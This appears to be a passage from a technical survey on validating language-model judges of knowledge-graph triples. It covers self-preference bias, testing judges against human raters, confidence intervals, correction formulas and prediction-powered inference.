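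If a model has learned the false fact that the Ducks play football, it can produce the false triple and then confirm it as the judge. This risk is greatest when the judge relies on memory. Hiding which model wrote the triple or asking GPT-4 to be stricter with its own work wouldn't help.

Few studies have tested self-preference on knowledge graphs. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) evaluates a method that uses a language model to fill in missing triples, using two models as judges. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 33.7% of the triples it had helped to produce for one set of questions, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted 14.1% of them. Qwen2.5-7B was the more lenient judge of the triples it had helped to produce itself.

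The paper attributes this to self-judging bias. The reversal is good evidence that more than general strictness is involved, since a judge that was only stricter would have been stricter on both sets. But shared errors would produce the same reversal. The comparison also had no human labels, so 14.1% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than 33.7%. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model and may have rejected many good triples.

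*Rule2Text* (2025) asked models to explain rules found in knowledge graphs in plain English. In a preliminary study, GPT-4o mini favoured its own explanations and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not. Those explanations are prose, though, so this result may not apply to triples.

Some indirect evidence suggests that self-preference and family preference don't always inflate a graph's score noticeably. In Pan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 was often too strict with its own extractions. In Acharya and colleagues' climate study, one Gemini model gave another's triples the same score as the human majority did. But neither study had the judge assess another developer's triples for comparison, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed.

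No published study appears to have had GPT-4 judge both its own triples and another extractor's, with human labels for each. Such a test would be fairly simple. Suppose GPT-4 accepted 40 of 100 wrong triples of its own and 20 of 100 from the other extractor, while a judge from another developer accepted 25 of each. That would point to self-preference or to shared errors, where GPT-4 makes the same mistakes as a judge that it made as an extractor. To tell these apart, researchers could put GPT-4's wrong facts into the other extractor's wording. If GPT-4 still accepted them, shared errors would be the more likely cause.

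### Choosing a remedy

The usual advice is to use a judge from another developer. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model or model family for evaluation, but warns that models trained on much of the same text may still share preferences. They may share factual errors for the same reason.

A more independent judge can also be less accurate. On LiveCodeBench, Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was only 1.3, but 21% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-5's. There is good reason not to use GPT-5 to compare its own programs with a rival's, but it might still be the better judge for someone who only wants to find faulty programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a ratio of 1.8 and 5% of its verdicts wrong, would be a sensible compromise. A graph's owner faces the same choice, and independence alone isn't a good reason to replace a strong judge with a weak one.

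Hiding authorship takes very little effort. The prompt shouldn't mention which model extracted the triples, and the judging should take place in a new conversation, separate from the extraction. A request to "check the triples you just wrote" tells the judge that the output is its own, and that label changed scores in Chae and colleagues' study. Converting all relation names to one standard list would also remove some clues about the author, though none of these steps corrects an error that the extractor and the judge share.

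Using several judges can dilute one judge's bias, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench with a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4. In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to adjust ten judges' ratings towards their consensus, which raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81.

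Changing the prompt has had weaker or less consistent effects. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, which would reduce LongCat-Flash-Chat's 30.7 points to about 21. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduced harmful bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction in GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judging one answer at a time seems safer, as Pombal and colleagues measured much more self-preference when judges compared two answers directly.

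Outside evidence is the most promising remedy for shared errors, because the judge can check its answers against it. The evidence needs to come from a source other than the extractor. GPT-5.1 wrote both the triples in GPTKB 2.0 and their accompanying descriptions, so a career it invented for someone could appear in both. *Rule2Text* similarly designed its prompt to keep the judge from writing its own explanation first, since the judge might treat a mistaken one as the correct answer.

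Pombal and colleagues' results suggest why giving the judge evidence should reduce self-preference, although they didn't test this directly. Self-preference was small on IFEval, where the judge could see everything it needed, and often much larger on LiveCodeBench, where it had to work out what a program would do. Judging faithfulness against a short passage is more like IFEval. Using the same model as extractor and judge is riskiest when it judges factual accuracy from memory, because it has nothing to check against.

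## Testing a judge against human raters before relying on it

Hiding authorship or switching to another developer's judge may reduce bias, but neither shows whether the judge is good enough for a particular graph. To find that out, the graph's owner needs people to label some of its triples and then has to compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. A sound study of this kind has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as a correct triple, and give the same rules to the raters and the judge. The rules should state whether they are checking faithfulness or factual accuracy, and settle predictable disputes, such as whether "football" includes the American game.
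2. Draw a random sample from the graph itself, before any filter has removed the doubtful triples. Results from a benchmark or another graph may not carry over.
3. Have at least two people who know the subject label every triple separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. Measure how far the raters agree with each other. If they agree poorly, rewrite the rules before testing the judge.
5. Split the labelled triples in two. Use one part to choose the model and tune the prompt, and the other to test the final version once.
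6. Decide what result counts as a pass before looking at the test results.

The split matters because the best-scoring of several prompts usually scores above its true accuracy. If ten prompts are all 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them would score about 90% on a sample of 100 triples by chance alone. Splitting the sample by document is also safer, because triples from the same document often share names and phrasing, and a prompt tuned on some of them may do unusually well on the rest.

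Almost any result can look like a success if no pass mark was set in advance. The right pass mark depends on how the judge will be used. Finding bad triples, for example, requires high specificity, which a high overall agreement rate doesn't guarantee.

### Ratings that aren't independent

If raters see the judge's verdict and only say whether they agree, the judge's measured accuracy will probably be too high. Suppose a sample contains 20 false triples and the judge wrongly accepts 8 of them, so its specificity is 60%. If the raters go along with half of those mistakes, they will count only 16 triples as false. The judge rejected 12 of those 16, so its specificity will appear to be 75%. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out this problem, because raters who defer to the same verdicts also agree with each other more. The reviewers in the GRID study saw GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts, so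 the study's results may be inflated in this way.

Authors who rate their own system's output may be too generous, so outside raters are better. When no one else knows the field well enough, the authors can mix in triples from other extractors and hide which system produced each one.

Agreement between human raters can't be measured when each triple has only one rater, as in the study of Brazilian shopping triples. A fairly cheap alternative is to have two people rate every triple and a third settle their disagreements.

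The human ratings in *Rule2Text* avoided most of these problems. Three experts, trained on the graphs' notation and the scoring rules, each rated every explanation without knowing which model had written it. They then discussed a random subset and corrected some ratings. Discussion can improve the ratings, but it also makes them more similar, so researchers should calculate human–human agreement from the ratings given before the discussion.

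*TripleGrader* can handle much of the bookkeeping. It hides other people's grades until a rater has graded the triple, calculates weighted kappa, and drops a triple's old grades when the team publishes a reworded version. However, it is designed for human graders, so the owner has to keep the judge's verdicts out of the uploaded file and compare them with the human grades later in another program. Grades run from 0 to 10, so a team testing a yes-or-no judge must agree on a cutoff or use only 0 and 10.

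### Too few false triples

Even a large sample may contain too few false triples to estimate a judge's specificity precisely. Suppose raters label 200 triples and find 20 false ones, of which the judge rejects 16. Its specificity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%, so the judge could be accepting anywhere from one in twelve false triples to two in five. If it accepts 162 of the 180 correct triples, its sensitivity is 90%, with a much narrower interval of 85% to 94%.

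These figures use Wilson's interval, which works better than the simplest formula when the sample is small:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For specificity, n is the number of false triples (not the whole sample), p̂ is the share of them that the judge rejected, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the judge rejects 80% of the false triples and 10% of the graph is false, the interval narrows slowly:

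| False triples in the sample | Triples to label | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 500 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 71–87% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 75–84% |

A pass mark should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. A judge that rejects 16 of 20 false triples has an observed specificity of 80%, but the sample is too small to show that its true specificity is at least 75%. Even a large sample may contain few false triples. Three annotators labelled 1,000 climate-science triples for Acharya and colleagues, and a majority of them rejected only about 60.

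Kappa is also unstable when there are few bad triples. In an example from *TripleGrader*, three raters graded four triples, and 11 of the 12 grades were between 7 and 10. Kappa was −0.32, meaning agreement was worse than chance, because one rater gave a 3 to a triple that another gave a 10.

Planting artificial errors is an easy way to get more false triples, but a judge may catch them far more often than real errors, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

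Labeling extra triples from among those the judge rejected will turn up more false ones, but most of the errors found will be ones the judge has already caught. Suppose a judge rejects 1,000 of a graph's 10,000 triples, and raters label 200 of the rejected triples and 200 of the accepted ones. They find 120 false triples among the rejected and 6 among the accepted, so the judge had already rejected 95% of the false triples they found (120 of 126).

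That figure is far too high, because the accepted group represents nine times as many triples as the rejected group. Scaling both groups up to the full graph gives about 600 false triples that the judge rejected and 270 that it accepted, so the judge's specificity is about 69%. This estimate depends heavily on the 6 false triples found in the accepted group, and it is no more precise than an estimate from a random sample of 400.

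### Whether the judge can replace a rater

Researchers can test whether the judge does about as well as another human rater would, instead of choosing a threshold for kappa or accuracy. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this, which requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose experts A, B and C label 100 triples. The test leaves out A and compares both A and the judge with B and C. For each triple, A's score is the share of B and C who gave the same label as A, and the judge's score is calculated the same way. The higher score wins the triple. With yes-or-no labels, A and the judge tie if they give the same label or if B and C disagree.

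Let ρ_judge be the share of triples on which the judge wins or ties, and ρ_A the share on which A does. If the judge wins 6 times, A wins 10 times and they tie 84 times, ρ_judge is 0.90 and ρ_A is 0.94. The test statistic is:

$$t = \frac{\rho_A - \rho_{\text{judge}} - \varepsilon}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

n is the number of triples, and s is the standard deviation of a score that is 1 when A wins, −1 when the judge wins and 0 for a tie. In this example, s is 0.40. The allowance ε is how far the judge may fall behind a person, given that it is cheaper and faster. With ε at 0.2, t is (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.04, or −4, which is strong evidence that the judge is less than 0.2 behind A. The judge therefore "beats" A.

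The researchers repeat the test with B left out and then with C left out. Running several tests raises the chance that the judge beats a rater by luck, so they apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which requires smaller p-values. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

In the example, the judge "beat" A even though A did better. With ε at 0.1, t would be −1.5 (a p-value of about 0.07), and the judge would not beat A. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more. In their experiments, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. Because the choice of ε can decide the outcome, researchers should fix and justify it before the test.

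They tried six models on ten datasets, none of which consisted of knowledge-graph triples. Results varied widely by task. On a subset of MT-Bench, the benchmark that helped make GPT-4 popular as a judge, GPT-4o didn't beat any of the three experts, even with ε at 0.2. This doesn't prove GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had rated only about 82 comparisons, most comparisons had just two raters, and the experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. A judge can fail this test because the human ratings are too few or too inconsistent.

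For knowledge graphs, the basic test has a serious flaw, because it can pass a useless judge that accepts every triple. Suppose 91 of 100 triples are correct, all three experts label every triple correctly, and the judge accepts all 100. The judge ties with each expert on the 91 correct triples and loses on the 9 false ones, so it is only 0.09 behind. With ε at 0.2, t is about −3.8 against every expert, and the judge passes.

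Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in real data. When experts scored summaries for consistency with the original article, 89% of the majority scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed, while other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Mistral 7B's scores for all aspects of the summaries had a correlation of just 0.12 with the experts'.

Their solution is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its label is, taking the majority vote of the remaining raters as the label. The 9 false triples together then count as much as the 91 correct ones, and the judge that accepts everything fails, scoring 0.50 behind each expert. But the weighting also reduces the sample's effective size from 100 triples to about 33. Anyone testing a judge on a mostly correct graph should use the weighted version and label more than 100 triples.

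A judge can also pass the test because the human raters are poor, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to describe the raters and report how well they agree with each other. They accept researchers as raters if those researchers have experience with the task. When only one expert is available, researchers can test whether the judge agrees with that expert better than non-experts do. That could suit a company with one financial analyst and several trained assistants.

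The original test also works best when the same people rate every item, which is hard to arrange for a large sample. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement, so different experts could rate different parts of a graph, though each triple would still need more than one rating. The new test repeatedly draws a group of human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating, and compares agreement within the mixed groups with agreement within the all-human groups. The judge passes only if any drop in agreement within the mixed groups is statistically significantly smaller than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real set-ups.

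### Triples with more than one defensible label

The alternative annotator test rewards a judge for matching the majority of raters, but some triples don't have a single right label. The triple (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, hockey) follows normal American usage but is ambiguous in a graph for international readers. A rater who must choose between "correct" and "incorrect" may find both defensible, and the label won't show that.

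Such triples can make a worse judge look better. Suppose a sample has 80 clear triples and 20 ambiguous ones, and that people who have to choose reject the ambiguous ones:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear triples judged correctly | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Verdict on the ambiguous triples | Accepts all 20 | Rejects all 20 |
| Agreement with the raters' labels | 80% | 90% |
| Verdicts that the raters would find defensible | 100% | 90% |

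The usual comparison favours judge B, although it made ten real mistakes and judge A made none.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable, and call the selected labels a response set. They prove that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover these sets, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe" for items where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

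The researchers tested the effect with five models that rated how toxic online comments were. The human raters had to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When the assumed share was 30%, the usual method picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which agreed with people 55% of the time on whether to block a comment, while Mistral Small agreed 84% of the time. When it was 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge.

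A revised version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, has broader evidence from 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, the usual method picked a judge that performed 31% worse than the one picked with response sets. Most triples are probably less ambiguous than judgements of toxicity, but Allen and Groth's examples, such as whether chocolate is "made from" sugar, show that triples can be ambiguous too.

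The simplest precaution is to give raters and the judge a third option, "either verdict is defensible". It should be separate from "I can't tell", which may only mean that the source text is missing or the rater doesn't know the subject. If the graph's owner can write a rule that settles these cases in advance, that is better still.

More ratings per item help too. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. With only one rating, the yes-or-no decision differed from the whole population's for 30% of items. But when a task's options covered every case, one rating per item worked as well as three did on a task whose options left cases out, so better options can save a lot of work.

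### Pass marks set in advance

*BLADE* is a good example of deciding in advance what a panel of judges must achieve. Its researchers wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label triples missing from five graphs. They first chose the prompt and confidence thresholds using 2,000 triples from CoDEx-M, a benchmark that includes triples people had verified as false. They then tested the judges on 20,622 others, half true and half false.

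To pass, the panel had to decide at least 45% of the triples, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of at least 0.90 on those it decided. At least 90% of its "true" labels and at least 90% of its "false" labels had to be correct. The three judges also had to agree with one another at a kappa of at least 0.60. If the panel failed, the researchers would report the failure and not use its labels.

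| Judge or rule | Decided | Balanced accuracy | "True" verdicts that were right | "False" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.0% | 0.887 | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.0% | 0.895 | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 0.872 | 86.9% | 87.6% |
| All three agree with high confidence | 66.8% | 0.947 | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Each judge alone would have narrowly failed, but the unanimous panel passed with a kappa of 0.69. It passed partly because it left a third of the triples undecided, and those are excluded from the accuracy figures.

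The test also had a different mix of triples from the real task. The researchers next gave the panel 4,000 missing triples. It decided 2,216 of them and called 354 of those (16%) true. If its error rates were the same as in the test, only about 12% of the decided triples were really true, and about 72% of the "true" verdicts were right, well below the pass mark of 90%. The error rates may have differed on the new triples, but this shows why the test sample should come from the graph or pool that the judge will assess.

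### Why judges can't validate one another

The kappa of 0.69 in *BLADE* measures how far the three judges agreed with each other, not with people. Their agreement was only an extra condition, because the other pass marks relied on CoDEx-M's labels. Without such labels, agreement among judges would be weak evidence that they were right. If three judges all read "linked to" as "causes", they will accept the same false triples, and their kappa could be close to 1.

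Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared human raters with a panel of LLM judges. The 25 models described their own behaviour in a questionnaire and answered ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 2,500 of the answers on qualities such as verbosity and responsiveness, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

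The judges' ratings of the models correlated with the human ratings at 0.51, averaged over the five qualities. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used only the judges might have concluded that the questionnaire worked, and checking whether the judges agreed with each other wouldn't have revealed the problem. Contreras calls this finding suggestive because it rests on 25 models and a p-value of 0.04.

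The judges' verbosity ratings also followed answer length more closely than people's did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.44). Much of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings, which were far fewer, rather than from a strong bias shared by the judges. The study estimates the reliability of the human verbosity scores at 0.31. Dividing 0.44 by the square root of 0.31, the standard correction for such noise, gives about 0.79, which is not far below the judges' 0.87.

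The study is therefore weak evidence about how large the judges' shared biases are. Human ratings are needed whatever the size of those biases, because comparing judges with each other can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. Human ratings don't always cost much, either. Contreras paid raters $2.50 per session, or about $380 in total if each of the 151 took part once. Experts who can check triples about medicine or finance would charge far more, but a few hundred triples may be enough to show that a judge is unfit.

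## Combining an imperfect judge with human checks

People who have labelled a few hundred triples to test a judge can use the same labels to correct its estimate of the graph's accuracy. If the judge is poor, the human labels alone may give a better estimate than the corrected one.

### Undoing the judge's errors

The earlier formula for μ̂, the share of triples that a judge accepts, also works in reverse. Collecting the terms that contain μ, the graph's true accuracy, gives μ̂ = μ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity). Solving for μ gives the correction:

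$$\mu = \frac{\hat{\mu} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

On DBpedia, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 47% of the triples, with a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of 0.82. The formula gives (0.47 + 0.82 − 1) / (0.52 + 0.82 − 1) = 0.29 / 0.34, or about 85%, which is the true figure. This only checks the arithmetic, because Marchesin and colleagues measured both rates on the same triples. An owner would have to estimate the rates from a sample, and a small error in either one changes the answer:

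| Sensitivity used | Specificity used | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.82 | 85% |
| 0.52 | 0.77 | 83% |
| 0.52 | 0.87 | 87% |
| 0.47 | 0.82 | 100% |
| 0.57 | 0.82 | 74% |

A five-point error in specificity changes the corrected figure by only about two points, because few of the triples are false. The same error in sensitivity changes it by 11 to 15 points. Specificity matters more when most of the triples are false. On FactBench, where 28% of the triples are true, lowering DeepSeek-V3's specificity from 0.94 to 0.89 would reduce the corrected figure from 29% to 22%.

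Error rates from another graph can make the estimate worse than no correction. With DeepSeek-V3's rates from NELL (0.82 and 0.65), the corrected accuracy of DBpedia would be 26%, further from 85% than the raw 47%. Using the DBpedia rates to correct the judge's 78% for NELL gives 176%, which is impossible.

The judge's error rates can also differ within a graph, for example between relations about sport and medicine. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that can use separate error rates for different parts of the data. Applying it to a graph would require labelling enough triples in each part.

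### How uncertain the corrected figure is

Lee and colleagues combine three sources of uncertainty. If q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

$$\frac{\dfrac{\hat{\mu}(1-\hat{\mu})}{n} + (1-\mu)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \mu^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of triples the judge has evaluated, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true and false triples that people have labelled. Evaluating more triples with the judge shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only if people label more triples. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies all three terms.

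Suppose people label 200 DBpedia triples and find 170 true and 30 false, and the judge labels so many triples that the first term is negligible. The corrected estimate from DeepSeek-V3 would then be 85% plus or minus 20 points. Using the human labels alone would give a margin of only about 5 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone. By their condition, if 91% of a graph's statements are true, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both to do better. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

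The correction removes bias when its assumptions hold. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini was used to estimate how often each of six chatbots won on Chatbot Arena, with a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals spanned 18 to 27 points, too wide to separate two similar chatbots.

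### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that subtracts the judge's scores from the human labels on a labelled sample, then adds the average difference to the judge's average over the remaining triples. The method doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose people accept 88% of a random sample of 200 triples, while the judge accepts 49% of the same sample and 47% of the rest of the graph. The gap between people and the judge on the sample is 39 points, so the estimate is 47 + 39 = 86%. This is lower than 88% because the judge accepted slightly less of the rest of the graph, which suggests that the sample may have been a little better than average.

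If the judge is noisy, that two-point difference may mean very little. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, for how far to follow the judge:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\hat{\mu} - \bar{j})$$

Here h̄ is the share of the sample that people accept, j̄ is the share of the same sample that the judge accepts, and μ̂ is the share the judge accepts outside the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

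The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia, the best λ is only about 0.17. The table shows each method's margin of error in percentage points, calculated from the formulas above for 200 human labels and a very large number of judged triples.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia (85% true) | Judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity (91% true) |
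|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±4.9 | ±4.0 |
| Correction formula | ±19.7 | ±5.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±7.5 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±4.8 | ±3.2 |

The weighted version is clearly the best choice for someone with a random sample of labels from the graph itself. Using DeepSeek-V3 barely improves its results, but doesn't make them worse.

The correction formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the share of true triples differs between the labelled sample and the graph. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity is calibrated on a benchmark in which half of the triples are true. People and the judge each accept 50% of the benchmark, so the gap between them is zero. On a graph that is 91% true, the judge accepts 83%, and prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 would leave that figure unchanged. The correction formula gives the correct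 91%.

Lee and colleagues make this argument for the formula, and it holds as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of triples. That is plausible if only the mix of true and false triples has changed, but risky to assume across graphs, as DeepSeek-V3's error rates on NELL and DBpedia show.

Prediction-powered inference also depends on how people choose and use the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on housing prices in which reusing a model's training data to correct it made the confidence intervals too narrow. Correcting a judge with the same triples that helped tune its prompt carries a similar risk. Song and colleagues also found that when a label's value affected whether it was missing, every method was biased, including using human labels alone. This could happen if raters skip triples they find suspicious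 but can't disprove.

### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, any method that combines a judge with human labels needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many of those labels for an unbiased estimate as it would without the judge. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at most 25% of the human labels, and a correlation of 0.8 saves at most 64%.

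They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. Even unlimited verdicts from such a judge can at best halve the human work. For a graph, the evaluated model is the extractor, so the limit applies if 91% of the extractor's triples are correct and the judge is right in 90% of its verdicts. The judge in the right-hand column of the table above fits this description, and it would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 37%.

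When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's MT-Bench verdicts to estimate how often experts preferred each of six chatbots, the best possible saving came close to half for some chatbots but stayed below that limit for all six. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, judges saved more than half only when leading models of the time assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that accepts every triple in a mostly correct graph saves no labels at all.

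The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task being judged, as may be true of checking a triple against a quotation. On the climate triples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the annotators' majority was 0.798. A correlation can't be lower than a positive kappa, so the best possible saving in labelling was at least 64%. This suggests that judges of faithfulness can save a lot of labelling. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, working from memory on DBpedia, would have saved about 6%.

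### Comparing two extractors

It is tempting to measure a judge's error rates on one extractor's triples and use them to correct its scores for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Mistral Large judged the answers:

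| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen 2.5, with an interval that seemed to rule out a tie. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma 3. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 1.09 for Gemma 3's, barely above the 1 expected from guessing. Prediction-powered inference correctly ranked Gemma 3 first but greatly exaggerated its lead.

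A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. In mathematics, the two models performed almost equally well, and the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 almost 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is raw or corrected, which method corrected it, how many labels it used and whether the compared models shared them. A report should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and state which sources of random error the intervals cover. If the judge is weak or uneven, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than try several estimators and keep the most flattering result. Most papers that use a model judge to score a graph report none of this.

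### Using the models' votes to plan the sample

Marchesin and colleagues keep the models' verdicts out of the estimate altogether. The models only help to decide which triples people should label:

1. Command R, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo each vote from memory on whether each triple is true. A triple with three yes votes scores 0.75.
2. A program groups the triples by subject and averages their scores. If three triples about the Anaheim Ducks score 1, 1 and 0.25, the team scores 0.75.
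3. The program sorts the subjects into at most ten groups, or strata, with similar scores. If all the scores in a group are the same, it merges the group with its nearest neighbour.
4. People label a few triples from every group. The program then repeatedly picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and a subject within it, and people label up to three of that subject's triples.
5. After each batch, the program averages the groups' accuracies, weighted by size, and calculates a 95% interval. The labelling stops when the margin of error is 5 points or less.

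The table shows how many triples people had to label, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs that used existing human labels:

| Source of the groups | NELL | DBpedia | FactBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 116 | 224 | 252 |
| Random votes | 109 | 222 | 252 |
| Best single model | 78 | 203 | 205 |
| Four models | 54 | 195 | 200 |
| True accuracy of each subject | 42 | 46 | 102 |

On NELL, the votes cut the number of labels by more than half. With three experts each paid $5.71 per triple, the cost fell from $1,987 to $926, including about $1 for the models. But the number of labels varied a lot between runs, averaging 54 with a standard deviation of 40.

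On DBpedia the saving was only 13%. The last row shows that perfect groups would have saved nearly 80%, so the small saving was due to the votes. Groups must differ greatly in accuracy before sampling them separately saves much labeling. If half of a graph were 98% true and the other half 72% true, sampling each half separately would reduce the number of labels by only about 13%.

Bad votes mean that people have to label more triples than they would with good votes, but they don't bias the result. Suppose all four models wrongly reject the triple that says the Ducks play ice hockey. The team lands in a low-scoring group, but people who label its triples still mark that one as correct, which raises the group's accuracy. Because the group now mixes good and bad triples, people have to label more of them to reach the same margin of error. At worst the votes are random, and the table shows that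 random votes require about as much labelling as having no groups.

The stopping rule may introduce a small bias of its own. The average estimate for DBpedia was 87%, two points too high. A sample that happens to contain few false triples has a narrow interval, so labelling is likely to stop early on samples that overstate the graph's accuracy. Setting a minimum number of labels would probably reduce this effect.

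Having four models vote on every triple in a very large graph would cost too much. For three versions of YAGO with about 20 million triples each, the models voted on a random 50,000, and small language models learned to imitate their votes on the rest. The four models' votes cost $34 per graph, and people needed 8% to 15% fewer labels than without grouping the triples. The false triples in these graphs were artificial, so the saving on real errors could differ.

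### Sending people the disputed triples

These methods all estimate a graph's accuracy but don't repair it. *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of dividing the checking between people and models. It used a graph of computer science claims, such as (text classification, includes, text processing), extracted from 6.7 million papers. The extraction software already checked claims with a trained classifier and a set of schema rules.

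They tried nine workflows on 3,600 triples that three experts had labelled. These are some of the results with GPT-4o, which judged triples in batches of 100 without seeing the papers and took a majority vote over three runs:

| Who checks the triples | Kept triples that are correct | Correct triples kept | F1 | Triples for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checks only | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 |
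| GPT-4o only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Existing checks, then GPT-4o on all they keep | 87% | 62% | 72% | 0 |
| GPT-4o settles the classifier's uncertain cases | 78% | 77% | 77% | 0 |
| People settle disputes between GPT-4o and the classifier | 80% | 82% | 81% | 423 |
| Existing checks, then people on all they keep | 93% | 71% | 81% | 1,800 |
| People only | 88% | 87% | 87% | 3,600 |

GPT-4o alone did worse than the checks already in place. As a final filter, it removed many bad triples but also many good ones, so it would suit a graph in which errors do far more harm than gaps. Having people check only the disputed triples gave the same F1 as having them check every triple the software kept, with less than a quarter of the work.

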